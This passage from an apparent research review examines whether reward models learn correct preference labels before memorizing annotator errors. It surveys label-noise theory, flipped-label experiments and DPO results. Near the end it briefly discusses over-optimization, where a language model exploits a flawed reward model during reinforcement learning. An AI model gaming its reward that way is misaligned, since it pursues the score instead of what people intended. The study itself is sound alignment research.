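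Im and Li argue that short training matches practice, since developers fine-tune language models for a limited number of steps to avoid overfitting. But the formal theorem's conditions are much stricter. For DPO, they imply that no margin has risen above about 0.01 when the guarantee ends, so the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.688 at best. The theorem therefore describes the initial direction of training but doesn't cover the later phase in which a model might memorize errors.

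The theorem's conditions on the data are just as demanding. The average directions of the two groups must be more than 157 degrees apart, which is almost opposite, and the conditions can be met only with more than 26 billion pairs. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to any real preference dataset. The effect itself may need less data, since constants in proofs of this kind are often very loose.

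The paper's own measurements show how far a real language model is from these conditions. Im and Li used statements from Anthropic's persona datasets, which test whether a model expresses a given attitude. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the representations within each group were tightly bunched, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to the group's mean, but the groups were close together. The distance between the two group means was 5.1 for a desire to remove safety precautions and 18.3 for a willingness to make acausal trades (deals between parties that cannot communicate). The representations had an average length of about 140, so if both measurements use the same scale, the angles between the groups were only about 2 and 8 degrees.

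The effect of noise nevertheless largely matched the theory's prediction. Im and Li fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs with noise rates from 0 to 50 percent. Accuracy held up under more noise for the behaviour whose groups were further apart. Separation and robustness were both lowest in a smaller model and highest in a version of Llama-3.1-8B already trained to follow instructions. These results support the idea that shared structure protects a model against random errors. Im and Li measured accuracy only at the end of training, so the results don't show whether the models fitted clean labels before flipped ones.

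### Which assumptions does a fine-tuned language model meet?

A reward model meets some of these assumptions and clearly violates others.

| Assumption | Where it appears | Fine-tuned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry loss or an equivalent | Liu and colleagues; Im and Li (for DPO) | Met |
| Wrong labels are a minority among similar examples | All three | Plausible for random errors, often false for systematic ones |
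| Examples form tight, well-separated groups | All three | Uncertain for open-ended responses |
| Training starts from random weights | Liu and colleagues; Li and colleagues | Usually true only of the new last layer |
| The trained part has at most one hidden layer | All three | Not met when developers train the whole model |
| Plain gradient descent on all the data at once | All three | Not met, since developers usually train on small batches with a different algorithm |
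| Margins stay close to zero | Im and Li | Met only at the very start |

Starting from a pretrained model could strengthen or weaken the tendency to fit shared patterns first. A language model already represents similar texts in similar ways, so the training updates from related pairs can add up from the first step. This would strengthen the tendency, which is consistent with the greater robustness of the instruction-trained Llama. But a language model also represents many details that distinguish one text from another. In the 100-pair example, pretraining may strengthen both the shared feature and the private ones, and the theory doesn't determine which gains more.

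The training algorithm also matters. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. In the 100-pair example, Adam's first step would move w and every private weight by the same amount. The margins of clean pairs would rise by twice that amount, while those of flipped pairs would stay at zero. The model would still fit clean labels first, but the gap in loss would be smaller. Real networks have no weights reserved for single pairs, so Adam's effect on them is probably weaker.

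Experiments on image networks suggest that Adam makes the two phases less distinct but doesn't remove them. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (Sharon and Dar, 2024) compared networks' internal representations at different points over as many as 4,000 epochs. The change from general learning to memorization was less distinct with Adam than with stochastic gradient descent, which is ordinary gradient descent on small batches. It was more distinct in vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, than in ResNets. The rise and fall in test accuracy that Yao and colleagues reported also occurred with Adam.

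None of the three proofs covers single-epoch training. Each training step in the proofs uses the whole training set, so step 240 in the 100-pair example is also the 240th epoch. In a single pass over data without duplicates, the loss on a pair just before its update can't reflect memorization of its label, because the model has not yet trained on it. Memorization can be detected only by testing the pair again later. How many passes memorization takes depends on the learning rate and on how easily the model can tell one pair from the rest, and the effects of both have to be measured on real reward models.

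## When does this order weaken or reverse?

The order is most reliable when experimenters pick the wrong labels uniformly at random. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) trained fully connected networks on such labels. At epoch 5, the networks still predicted the true category for 96 percent of the mislabelled examples when 20 percent of labels were wrong, and for 83 percent when 80 percent were wrong. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, and memorization began around epochs 10 to 12. But wrong labels in real datasets come from people or other models, and networks fit many of those sooner than random ones.

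### Human errors on images

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to relabel all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, with three workers labelling each image. They built training sets with different noise rates from these labels. The majority label was wrong for 9 percent of images, and a single worker's label was wrong for about 18 percent. A "worst" set uses a wrong label whenever any of the three workers gave one, which raises the noise rate to 40 percent. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 narrower categories, one worker labelled each image and 40 percent of the labels were wrong.

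The researchers then made a synthetic version of the dataset with the same rates of confusion between categories, but with the mislabelled images chosen at random. If workers labelled a quarter of the trucks as cars, the synthetic version labels a randomly chosen quarter of the trucks as cars.

They trained a ResNet-34 on both versions and counted an image as memorized once the network gave any category a probability above 95 percent. At the same noise rate, the network memorized images more readily with human labels than with synthetic ones. Its test accuracy was also lower, by 4.4 percentage points on the majority-label set and 9.0 on the worst set. On CIFAR-100 the accuracy gap was only 1.2 points.

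Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to people making mistakes on misleading images. To test whether the errors depended on the image, they sorted each category into five clusters of similar images. The kinds and rates of error differed clearly between clusters with human labels but were nearly the same with synthetic labels. Many of the human errors are therefore systematic. Their measure counts these errors as memorized, although the network may have learned them from many similar images.

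Human errors don't remove the early phase altogether. Early-learning regularization, the training method that Liu and colleagues proposed alongside their proof, pulls a network towards its own earlier predictions, which should help only if those predictions are more accurate than the labels. On the worst set, it scored 1.6 points higher with human errors than with synthetic ones, and a more elaborate version reached 91 percent test accuracy, compared with 78 percent for standard training. So the network must have predicted the right category early in training for many of the images that people mislabelled.

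Errors can also be harder to spot when they swap similar categories, even if no human made them. In *Towards Robust Learning with Different Label Noise Distributions*, Ortego, Arazo and colleagues (2019) mislabelled small ImageNet pictures based on the confusions of trained networks, so similar categories were swapped more often. After 40 epochs, the losses of correctly and wrongly labelled pictures overlapped more with this noise at 50 percent than with uniform noise at 80 percent.

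### Errors in text

In *NoiseBench*, Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) ran the experiment closest to reward-model training. The task was to mark the names of people, places and organizations in 5,885 sentences from news articles. They collected six flawed sets of labels for these sentences, from experts, crowd workers, knowledge bases, hand-written rules and GPT-3.5, with noise rates from 5.5 to 45.6 percent. They also made a simulated version of each set, with random errors at the same confusion rates.

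They fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, in batches of 32 for up to 100 epochs. After each epoch, they compared its predictions on the training sentences with both the flawed labels and the correct ones. With simulated errors, the predictions matched the correct labels better at first, and the model memorized the errors later. With real errors, the predictions matched the flawed labels better at every measurement. A smaller model and a randomly initialized one behaved the same way, so pretraining doesn't explain the result.

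For example, crowd workers failed to mark "Olympic" as a name, which is an easy mistake to repeat, whereas the simulation left "Zurich" unmarked, which conflicts with the labels on other place names in the data.

The first measurement came after roughly 150 updates, so the usual order may have held briefly within the first epoch, but if so, it was of little use. When Merdjanovska and colleagues used correct test labels to choose the best epoch, which no developer could do in practice, the average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100) across the six flawed sets rose only from 74.4 to 75.1. Training only on the sentences without errors raised it to 84.7.

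Models can also learn the mistakes of a language model that labels their data. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa on such labels and tested it on new sentences. About 80 percent of the names XLM-RoBERTa missed or marked with the wrong boundaries were ones the labelling model also got wrong. XLM-RoBERTa can't have memorized these errors, because the sentences weren't in its training data. Some overlap would occur even if it hadn't learned the labelling model's mistakes, since some names are difficult for both models.

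Fine-tuned language models do show the usual order when the errors are random. In *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, Steele (2026) flipped 30 percent of the topic labels in a set of news articles and trained DistilBERT, a small language model, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Loss on the correct labels fell quickly, while loss on the flipped ones levelled off before falling. Models with higher-rank matrices, which have more adjustable values, memorized the flipped labels sooner. *DyGen* (2023) describes a similar pattern in the internal representations of pretrained models, where mislabelled texts stay close to their true category early in fine-tuning and later drift towards the assigned one.

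Steele also proves that a rank-r update to a d-by-k matrix can't fit every possible set of labels once there are more than r(d + k − r) examples. This limit does little to stop large models from memorizing annotator errors. For a rank-16 update to a single 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the limit is already about 131,000 examples, and developers usually adapt many matrices at once.

### Which patterns are easy for a given network

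Whether a network learns the truth before the errors also depends on its structure. In *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) hypothesize that a network learns more useful representations from noisy data when it is better aligned with the true function, and is less robust when it is better aligned with the noise. To measure alignment, they divide the network into modules and the function into matching parts, then ask how many examples each module needs to learn its part. The network is well aligned with the function if even the largest of these numbers is small. They prove the hypothesis for a simplified case in which the truth and the noise depend on the same features of the input.

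In one experiment, the task was to find the largest number of links at any point in a graph, which is a set of points joined by links. One network was built to sum over each point's neighbours and then take the maximum over all points. The task requires this same calculation, so the network had very little left to learn. The researchers added random amounts, averaging 10, to every training label. The network's outputs were far off, but its internal representation still varied almost linearly with the true answer, and a linear model trained on a few clean labels could predict the answer from it.

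These experiments examined networks after training, so they don't measure learning order directly. But a function that takes few examples to learn will probably also be learned early. For a reward model, a response's length is presumably much easier to compute than its factual accuracy, so a preference for longer answers could be easier to learn than the intended preference.

### A reversal in modular arithmetic

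Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found that networks fitted wrong labels before correct ones. They trained networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around so that 112 + 2 = 1. The training set held half of the 12,769 possible sums, some with random wrong answers, and every update used the whole set. Accuracy on the wrong answers rose first with several training algorithms, and the gap was widest when few answers were wrong. With 113 possible answers, a network would match a given wrong one by accident less than 1 percent of the time, so accidental matches don't explain the effect.

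Their explanation uses gradients. Let g_c be the gradient of the loss summed over the correct examples, g_n the gradient summed over the wrong ones, and N_c and N_n the numbers of examples. For a small training step, the loss per example falls in proportion to:

s_c = g_c · (g_c + g_n) / N_c for correct examples

s_n = g_n · (g_c + g_n) / N_n for wrong examples

Liu and Lu found that g_c · g_n was negative at the start of training, so the two groups partly opposed each other. Both s_c and s_n were still positive, and s_n was larger. They argue that each wrong example can receive a larger push from the update because there are few wrong examples.

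But a small group doesn't always get the larger push. In the earlier example with 80 clean and 20 flipped pairs, s_c is 15.25 and s_n is −14.75, because the clean pairs reinforce each other through the shared weight. In modular addition, correct answers don't reinforce each other this way at first. The sums 5 + 8 = 13 and 5 + 9 = 14 share a number but not an answer, so associating 5 with 13 makes the second sum harder to fit. The wrong answer 5 + 8 = 14 associates 5 with 14, just as 5 + 9 = 14 does. This probably explains part of the reversal and why it is stronger when most of the other answers are correct.

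Models trained on ordinary addition showed the usual order, learning the general pattern before memorizing errors. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on four-digit sums, 5 percent of them with wrong answers, and tracked the first digit of the answer. That digit depends mostly on the first digits of the two numbers, so correct examples share a simple pattern. By step 4,000 the model predicted the correct digit for nearly all the mislabelled sums, and it began to memorize the wrong digits only after step 5,000.

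Liu and Lu also report a reversal on MNIST, but their figures don't support it. With 5 percent label noise, the network matched 10.9 percent of the wrong labels and 2.9 percent of the correct ones after its first update. A network that is right on 2.9 percent of images and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other nine digits would match a random wrong label (1 − 0.029)/9 = 10.8 percent of the time without memorizing anything. After the second update, the network matched 46 percent of the correct labels and 6.5 percent of the wrong ones, close to the 6 percent that the same calculation gives.

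Even in modular arithmetic, fitting the errors first didn't stop the networks from learning the rule. The weights of their hidden units rise and fall like waves as the input number goes from 0 to 112. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each unit. With 80 percent of the training answers wrong, the filtered network was almost perfectly accurate on new sums, although the full network's outputs were heavily corrupted. The frequencies they removed mostly encoded the wrong answers. This filter relies on knowing the mathematics of the task, and it has no known equivalent for human preferences. A more general method of selecting useful units helped much less.

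### Rare but correct examples

Some correct labels can be fitted only by memorizing them. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, treats a dataset, such as bird photographs grouped by species and viewpoint, as a mixture of a few common groups and many rare ones. Many groups appear only once in a sample. If a model can't infer the label of such an example from the other examples, it has to memorize it.

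If the group makes up about 1/n of future cases, memorizing one label improves predictions for the whole group. If the group is far rarer, the benefit is negligible. A single example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so a model needs to memorize labels from both kinds of group to come close to the best possible accuracy.

Feldman calculates how much error results from not memorizing when 50,000 examples are drawn from 50,000 groups and the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17 percent of the examples are the only ones from their group, and each one that the model fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to its expected error, where n is the number of examples. With ten equally common labels, a model that doesn't memorize these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate of about 15 percent.

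The same reasoning applies to some wrong labels. If a lone example's label is more likely to be right than any alternative, the best policy is to fit it, even though such labels will sometimes be wrong. In a well-represented group, a model can infer the correct label from the other examples, so memorizing an error is unnecessary and may do harm.

Feldman shows that memorization is necessary but does not show that it happens late. However, a lone example shares few features with others, so the mechanism that delays learning random errors should delay learning it too. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization research, notes that mislabelled examples and useful rare ones are statistically indistinguishable during training. Stopping before memorization begins would prevent the model from learning the useful rare examples as well as the errors.

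It is uncertain how much this matters for reward models. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites supporting experiments on images and text but says it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets. Pretraining probably makes it matter less, because a model that has read about a rare topic may be able to rank two answers without having trained on a preference pair about it. Pretraining helps less with exceptions to a general preference, such as the very short chosen responses that Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models had to memorize.

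### How closely do these cases resemble reward-model training?

Liu and Lu's setting is the least similar, since it uses neither a pretrained model nor small batches. They expect the reversal to weaken or disappear with small batches, because each batch contains different wrong labels, so no single wrong label affects every training step.

*NoiseBench* resembles reward model training in its pretrained model, small batches and human errors, and differs mainly in its task and its many epochs. Training for a single epoch gives a reward model less opportunity to memorize individual labels, but it doesn't stop the model from learning errors that it can predict from the text. Annotators' slips of attention should therefore behave like the simulated errors in *NoiseBench*, while errors that arise because annotators repeatedly miss false statements in confident answers should behave more like the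 real ones.

Preference labels also have only two options, which leaves less room for error than most of the image experiments had. With ten categories and 80 percent uniform noise, the true label still appears on 20 percent of the examples in a category, and each wrong label on only 9 percent. With two options, wrong labels become the majority above 50 percent. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) flipped labels in a two-way task, judging reviews as positive or negative:

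| Model | No flipped labels | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91% | 89% | 76% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 94% | 82% | 58% |
| Llama-2-7B | 94% | 95% | 85% |

All three models lost at least nine points of accuracy when 40 percent of the labels were flipped at random. Because the flips were random, correct labels still outnumbered wrong ones among similar reviews. Human errors can cluster in one kind of pair and may outnumber the correct labels there, even if the overall noise rate is low.

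## What has been measured while reward models train on wrong labels?

Merdjanovska and colleagues had a flawed and a correct version of every label, and compared their models' predictions with both after each epoch to see which labels the models learned first. Researchers rarely do this with reward models. They mostly report a model's accuracy after training on wrong labels, and only a few studies follow individual preference pairs during training.

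### The losses of individual pairs

*Two Minds Better Than One* has the most detailed pair-level results. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HH-RLHF and computed each pair's Bradley-Terry loss at every epoch. They summarized each pair by the mean and variance of its loss and by its accuracy, which is the share of epochs in which the model scored the chosen response higher.

The half of the pairs with the lowest mean loss is called robust, and the other half non-robust. The half with the highest variance is called ambiguous, so every ambiguous pair is also either robust or non-robust. These cut-offs don't depend on how many labels are wrong. Even if a quarter of all labels were wrong and all of them fell in the non-robust half, half of that group's labels would still be right.

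Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on each group and on the full dataset, and used each one to train a language model with reinforcement learning. GPT-4 compared the language models' answers with reference answers on 300 prompts.

| Data for the reward model | Helpfulness: win / tie / loss (%) | Harmlessness: win / tie / loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Robust half | 40.7 / 37.7 / 21.6 | 64.3 / 18.0 / 17.7 |
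| Full dataset | 32.0 / 43.0 / 25.0 | 40.3 / 39.0 / 20.7 |
| Non-robust half | 20.3 / 49.7 / 30.0 | 34.0 / 46.0 / 20.0 |
| Ambiguous half | 25.3 / 27.3 / 47.4 | 23.3 / 58.7 / 18.0 |

Training on the robust half worked better than training on the full dataset, so adding the high-loss half made the reward model worse. With 300 prompts, each percentage has a standard error of up to about three points. Relative to that error, the gap is modest for helpfulness and large for harmlessness.

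However, the high-loss labels can't be mostly wrong. On harmlessness, the language model trained with the non-robust half won 34 percent of comparisons and lost 20 percent. If most of those labels had favoured the more harmful response, reinforcement learning should have made the model lose more often than it won.

The published examples are similarly mixed. In one non-robust pair, a user asks how to steal a neighbour's jewellery, and the chosen response explains how to break in while the rejected one declines. The annotator may have made an error, or may have been picking the more helpful answer, since HH-RLHF combines judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. In another, a user asks what "antisocial" means, and the chosen response shows no understanding of the question while the rejected one gives a reasonable definition. In a third, which is harder to judge, a new cat owner asks what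 to buy, and the chosen response is "What do you want to know?" while the rejected one is long and rambling.

The robust examples are easy, such as one in which a user asks whether littering is all right. One ambiguous pair has two sets of pizza instructions, and the chosen one opens by congratulating the user on an engagement the prompt doesn't mention. Zhang and colleagues picked these examples as illustrations and didn't relabel the groups, so the share of wrong labels in each group is unknown.

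If the ordering claim is true, we'd expect the loss on some pairs to stay high, because a model has a high loss on random errors until it memorizes them. But the three measures can't show what the model learned first, because they ignore the order of the epochs. Suppose one pair's margin rises from −2 to 0 to +2 over three epochs, giving losses of 2.13, 0.69 and 0.13, while another's falls from +2 to 0 to −2, giving the same losses in reverse. The model fits the first pair late and unlearns the second, yet both have a mean loss of 0.98, the same variance and an accuracy of one third.

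The paper also doesn't state how many epochs the averages cover. Its other reward models train for two epochs. If the same is true here, each variance is calculated from two values, and a pair's accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent.

### The missing curve

Researchers have made the measurement that would settle this question, but on models other than reward models. Du and colleagues plotted separate accuracy curves for correctly labelled and mislabelled sums, and scored the mislabelled ones against both the wrong and the right answers. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* tracks the share of wrong labels memorized in the same way. Its networks had memorized half of the wrong labels by epochs 18 to 23 and at least 96 percent by epoch 200.

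A limited search found no study that plots a reward model's accuracy on clean and flipped pairs separately over training steps. Such a plot matters because the order of learning can't be assumed, as Liu and Lu showed with modular addition. Three studies come close in different ways.

Zhang and colleagues trained a standard reward model on data with 40 percent of the labels flipped, then ranked the training pairs by their loss at the end of training. Of the 40 percent with the highest loss, 78 percent were flipped pairs, compared with an expected 40 percent in a random selection. There were as many high-loss pairs as flipped pairs, so the high-loss group also contained 78 percent of all flipped pairs.

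The final model therefore still fitted most flipped labels worse than most of the other labels, as the ordering claim predicts for a model that has memorized little. It had probably not memorized most of the flipped labels by then, but one snapshot can't show whether its agreement with them was falling, steady or already rising.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) plots training curves for groups of pairs, but it trains language models with DPO instead of training reward models. It follows GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF and, for Pythia, shows five epochs of training on a sample of 1,000 training pairs. It groups the pairs by whether the starting model ranked the two responses as the label does and whether the current model does, not by whether the label is wrong.

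Before overfitting began, DPO rarely changed which response in a pair the model ranked higher. The loss fell mainly because margins grew on pairs the model already ranked as labelled. On this evidence, DPO is slow to fit any label that contradicts the starting model's ranking, including correct labels. A separate reward model may behave differently, because its last layer is new and it starts with no meaningful ranking.

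*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) separates clean pairs from flipped ones during training, but it plots the weights that its training method assigns to them. These weights depend on how easily a small update could upset a pair's margin. A low weight therefore means that the margin is fragile and doesn't show whether the model agrees with the label.

### Accuracy after flipping labels

Experiments that flip labels and test the finished model are more common. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, and flipped each training label with probability 0, 20 or 40 percent. They used HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and Skywork-Reward, a curated set of 80,000 pairs.

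They tested the models on held-out pairs from the same dataset where possible, and on RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. The table gives the accuracy of the standard reward model.

| Training data | Test data | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | HH-RLHF | 68.05% | 66.47% | 59.99% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 72.60% | 67.26% | 62.60% |
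| HH-RLHF | RewardBench | 66.53% | 65.78% | 64.42% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench | 71.76% | 70.19% | – |
| Skywork-Reward | RewardBench | 83.85% | 69.41% | 60.60% |

The paper lists the missing value as 66.53 percent. That figure and all four category scores it is based on are identical to those for HH-RLHF without flips, so it is probably a copying error.

The drop in accuracy varies widely. Flipping 40 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF lowered the average RewardBench score by only two points, but individual categories changed more. Accuracy fell from 90.5 to 81.4 percent on ordinary chat and from 82.5 to 71.2 percent on safety, while on reasoning it rose from 63.6 to 72.5 percent. Flipped labels can't have taught the model to reason better. Since HH-RLHF consists of everyday conversations, the reasoning score may depend mostly on habits the model picked up by accident, such as preferring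 longer answers.

With Skywork-Reward, flipping 20 percent of the labels lowers accuracy by more than 14 points, and flipping 40 percent lowers it by 23, to not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. One possible reason is that curated data starts out better, so flips can do more damage. Another is that the training data overlaps with the test. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) marks the RewardBench scores of published Skywork reward models as possibly contaminated, meaning that some benchmark material may have been in their training data. If so, flipping the labels on that material trains the model to give wrong answers on the test.

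None of these results identifies why accuracy falls. Flipped labels can cancel out correct ones, so the model never learns a preference that only a few pairs share. Or the model may learn the preference and then weaken it by memorizing the flipped labels. Early stopping would help only in the second case. Telling the two cases apart requires measuring held-out accuracy during training as well as at the end.

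Jian and colleagues trained standard reward models with 10 to 50 percent of the labels flipped. Peak accuracy on RewardBench declined steadily as the share of flipped labels rose, so even perfect early stopping would not have recovered all the lost accuracy. At 50 percent, accuracy never rose above chance, which was unavoidable because labels flipped with a probability of one half contain no information about the originals.

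They also report accuracy by training step for a generative reward model, a language model that reads both responses and writes a verdict instead of returning a score.

| Labels flipped | Step 0 | Step 32 | Step 64 | Step 96 | Step 128 | Step 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81.4% | 83.4% | 86.2% | 86.7% | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 81.4% | 82.5% | 84.0% | 86.0% | 86.6% | 87.2% |
| 50% | 81.4% | 53.0% | 51.7% | 50.6% | 49.9% | 49.9% |

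With 20 percent of the labels flipped, the model learned more slowly but ended up just as accurate. It took about 96 steps to reach the accuracy that the model with unflipped labels reached in 64, or 1.5 times as many. This is close to the roughly 1.7 times expected from the 100-pair example, where 20 percent flips leave 60 percent of the initial pull on the shared weight. The agreement may be partly luck, because Jian and colleagues trained this model with reinforcement learning rather than the Bradley-Terry loss.

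Accuracy with 20 percent flips was still rising at step 160, so there is no sign that memorization had begun to reduce it. With 50 percent flips, the labels were uninformative, and 32 steps of training removed nearly all of the model's ability to rank pairs, even though it had ranked 81 percent correctly beforehand.

### Errors that were there before the flips

The percentages above count only the labels that experimenters flipped. Real datasets already contain errors, and flipping a wrong label makes it right. If a share n of the labels is wrong to begin with and experimenters flip each label with probability f, the share of wrong labels afterwards is

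n(1 − f) + (1 − n)f

Suppose 25 percent of the labels are wrong and experimenters flip a random 20 percent of all the labels. This corrects one fifth of the wrong labels, leaving 20 percentage points of the original errors, and makes one fifth of the right labels wrong, adding 15 points, for a total of 35 percent. Flipping 40 percent instead gives 15 + 30 = 45 percent.

| Wrong before flipping | Wrong after 20% flips | Wrong after 40% flips |
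|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 40% |
| 5% | 23% | 41% |
| 25% | 35% | 45% |

Zhang and colleagues cite 20 to 30 percent as the natural noise rate of HH-RLHF, a range that includes pairs where the better response is debatable. If only annotator mistakes count as noise, the rate is much lower and the correction makes little difference.

The excess of right over wrong labels, as a share of all labels, is (1 − 2n)(1 − 2f), where n is the natural error rate and f is the share of labels flipped. Flipping 40 percent of the labels reduces this excess to one fifth of what it was, whatever the natural error rate. By Im and Li's formula for DPO, 40 percent flips would therefore require at least 25 times as many pairs.

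The same rule applies within any group of similar pairs, including one in which annotators are usually wrong. If 60 percent of the labels in such a group favour a longer but worse answer, flipping 40 percent of the group's labels at random lowers this to 52 percent. Random flips therefore weaken the training signal from a systematic error as much as the signal from a real preference. A model trained on flipped labels might learn fewer of the annotators' systematic errors, which may help explain why some scores rise.

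Measured accuracy also needs to be corrected for wrong test labels. Zhang and colleagues measured a fall in accuracy from 68.05 to 59.99 percent on held-out HH-RLHF pairs. If a random 25 percent of the test labels are wrong, measured accuracy is 25 percent plus half the true accuracy, so true accuracy fell from about 86 to 70 percent, twice the measured fall. If only 5 percent are wrong, true accuracy fell from about 70 to 61 percent. The correction works only if the test errors are random.

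Natural errors among the unmodified pairs also make it harder to compare them with flipped pairs. *PLC-DPO* (2026) describes a variant of DPO that estimates, during training, the probability that each label is flipped. When 20 percent of the labels were flipped, a randomly chosen flipped pair received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unmodified pair about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

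This result is less weak than it looks, because even a perfect detector of wrong labels would not reach 100 percent. If a share n of the original labels was wrong, some flipped labels are now right and some unmodified ones are wrong. Counting ties as half, a perfect detector would rank a flipped pair above an unmodified one with probability (1 − n)² + n(1 − n) = 1 − n.

On held-out pairs without added flips, an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9 percent of the labels. If all of these were errors, a model that was always right would match only about 77 percent of the labels, and 73 percent would be close to perfect. The independent model makes mistakes too, so the real limit is probably higher. Counting every unmodified label as correct will still understate how differently a model treats right and wrong labels.

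### Replacing labels at random

Some experimenters replace labels with random ones instead of flipping them, which makes fewer labels wrong at the same percentage. With two options, about half of the replacements match the original, so replacing 50 percent of the labels reverses only about 25 percent.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B for five epochs on HelpSteer2. Its labels have seven levels, from −3 (the first response is much worse) to +3 (much better), with 0 for a tie, and the training loss takes these levels into account. They replaced some labels with a level drawn at random from the seven, so a replaced preference has a 3/7 chance of reversing and a 1/7 chance of becoming a tie. They tested the models on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which varies the style of the responses so that a model can't rely on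 appearance.

| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed | Preferences turned into ties | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 4% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 7% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 11% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 14% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

The result for 50 percent replacement is thus comparable to flipping about 20 percent of the labels. That replacement lowered the RewardBench score by nine points, a smaller drop than Zhang and colleagues found with Skywork-Reward but a larger one than they found with HH-RLHF.

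Small differences in the table mean little. In a second experiment, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels up or down by a single level, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. RewardBench accuracy was 80.8 percent with three quarters of the labels moved and 84.6 percent with all of them moved, which suggests that separate runs can differ by several points by chance. The four-point drop after replacing a quarter of the labels is within that range.

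With half the labels replaced, accuracy on safety pairs fell by only two points, to 87.8 percent. It fell from 72.8 to 63.6 percent on difficult chat pairs and from 80.4 to 61.9 percent on reasoning pairs. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that safety preferences have a clearer signal. The theory would predict the same pattern if many pairs share a preference for safe responses while fewer share each finer distinction.

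Their training curves also contain the best available evidence on how fast a reward model memorizes. When every label was random, the model's fit to its training labels barely improved over five epochs. With the original labels, it predicted the exact level for 60 percent of the training pairs and 30 percent of the test pairs. That gap implies a good deal of memorization, so the model could fit individual pairs, yet it barely fit the random labels.

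The image networks of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues eventually fitted random labels completely, but they began from random weights and trained for much longer. Five epochs may be too few for reward models to memorize random labels at an ordinary learning rate. This evidence is indirect, because a dataset of purely random labels contains no preferences to learn, and a model that is already fitting real preferences might learn a minority of wrong labels at a different speed. The curves with partly random labels don't show whether it does, because they combine replaced and original labels.

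### Effects on the language model

A reward model trained on flipped labels also produces a worse language model. Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on the original labels and another after flipping 30 percent of them, then used each in reinforcement learning. A public reward model from OpenAssistant scored the responses throughout, in place of human judges.

The independent score kept improving with the original labels but declined later in training with flipped labels, and the language model also drifted further from its starting point with flipped labels. The final win rates were 74.3 percent for the language model trained on original labels and 48.7 percent for the one trained on flipped labels. These add up to more than 100 percent, so the two models presumably faced a common opponent rather than each other. If a quarter of the original labels were already wrong, flipping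 30 percent of them raised the share of wrong labels from about 25 to 40 percent, rather than from 0 to 30.

The decline late in reinforcement learning is over-optimization. It isn't evidence of when the reward model learned its errors, because a policy can exploit a reward model that has learned only a weak version of the real preferences in the same way as one that has memorized flipped labels.

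Results with DPO are less consistent. Zhang and colleagues compared the trained models' responses with reference answers and counted each tie as half a win:

| Task | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 86.0% | 83.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | 71.0% | 69.5% | 76.0% |
| Summaries | 68.5% | 56.0% | 46.5% |

Summary quality fell the most, while the harmlessness score was highest when the most labels were flipped. That score rose because the model lost fewer comparisons and tied more, even though it won slightly fewer.

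Which labels are wrong can matter more than how many are wrong. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) labeled 300,000 pairs of responses using a 70-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. In one version, the higher-scoring response always won. In the other, they drew each label at random with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6 percent of the labels differed from those in the first version.

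This is a higher rate than the 30 percent flips in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but the changes are mainly to pairs of responses with similar true scores. Flipping labels uniformly reverses obvious preferences as often as slight ones. Here, the worse response wins 48 percent of the time when the true scores differ by 0.1, but only 5 percent of the time when they differ by 3.

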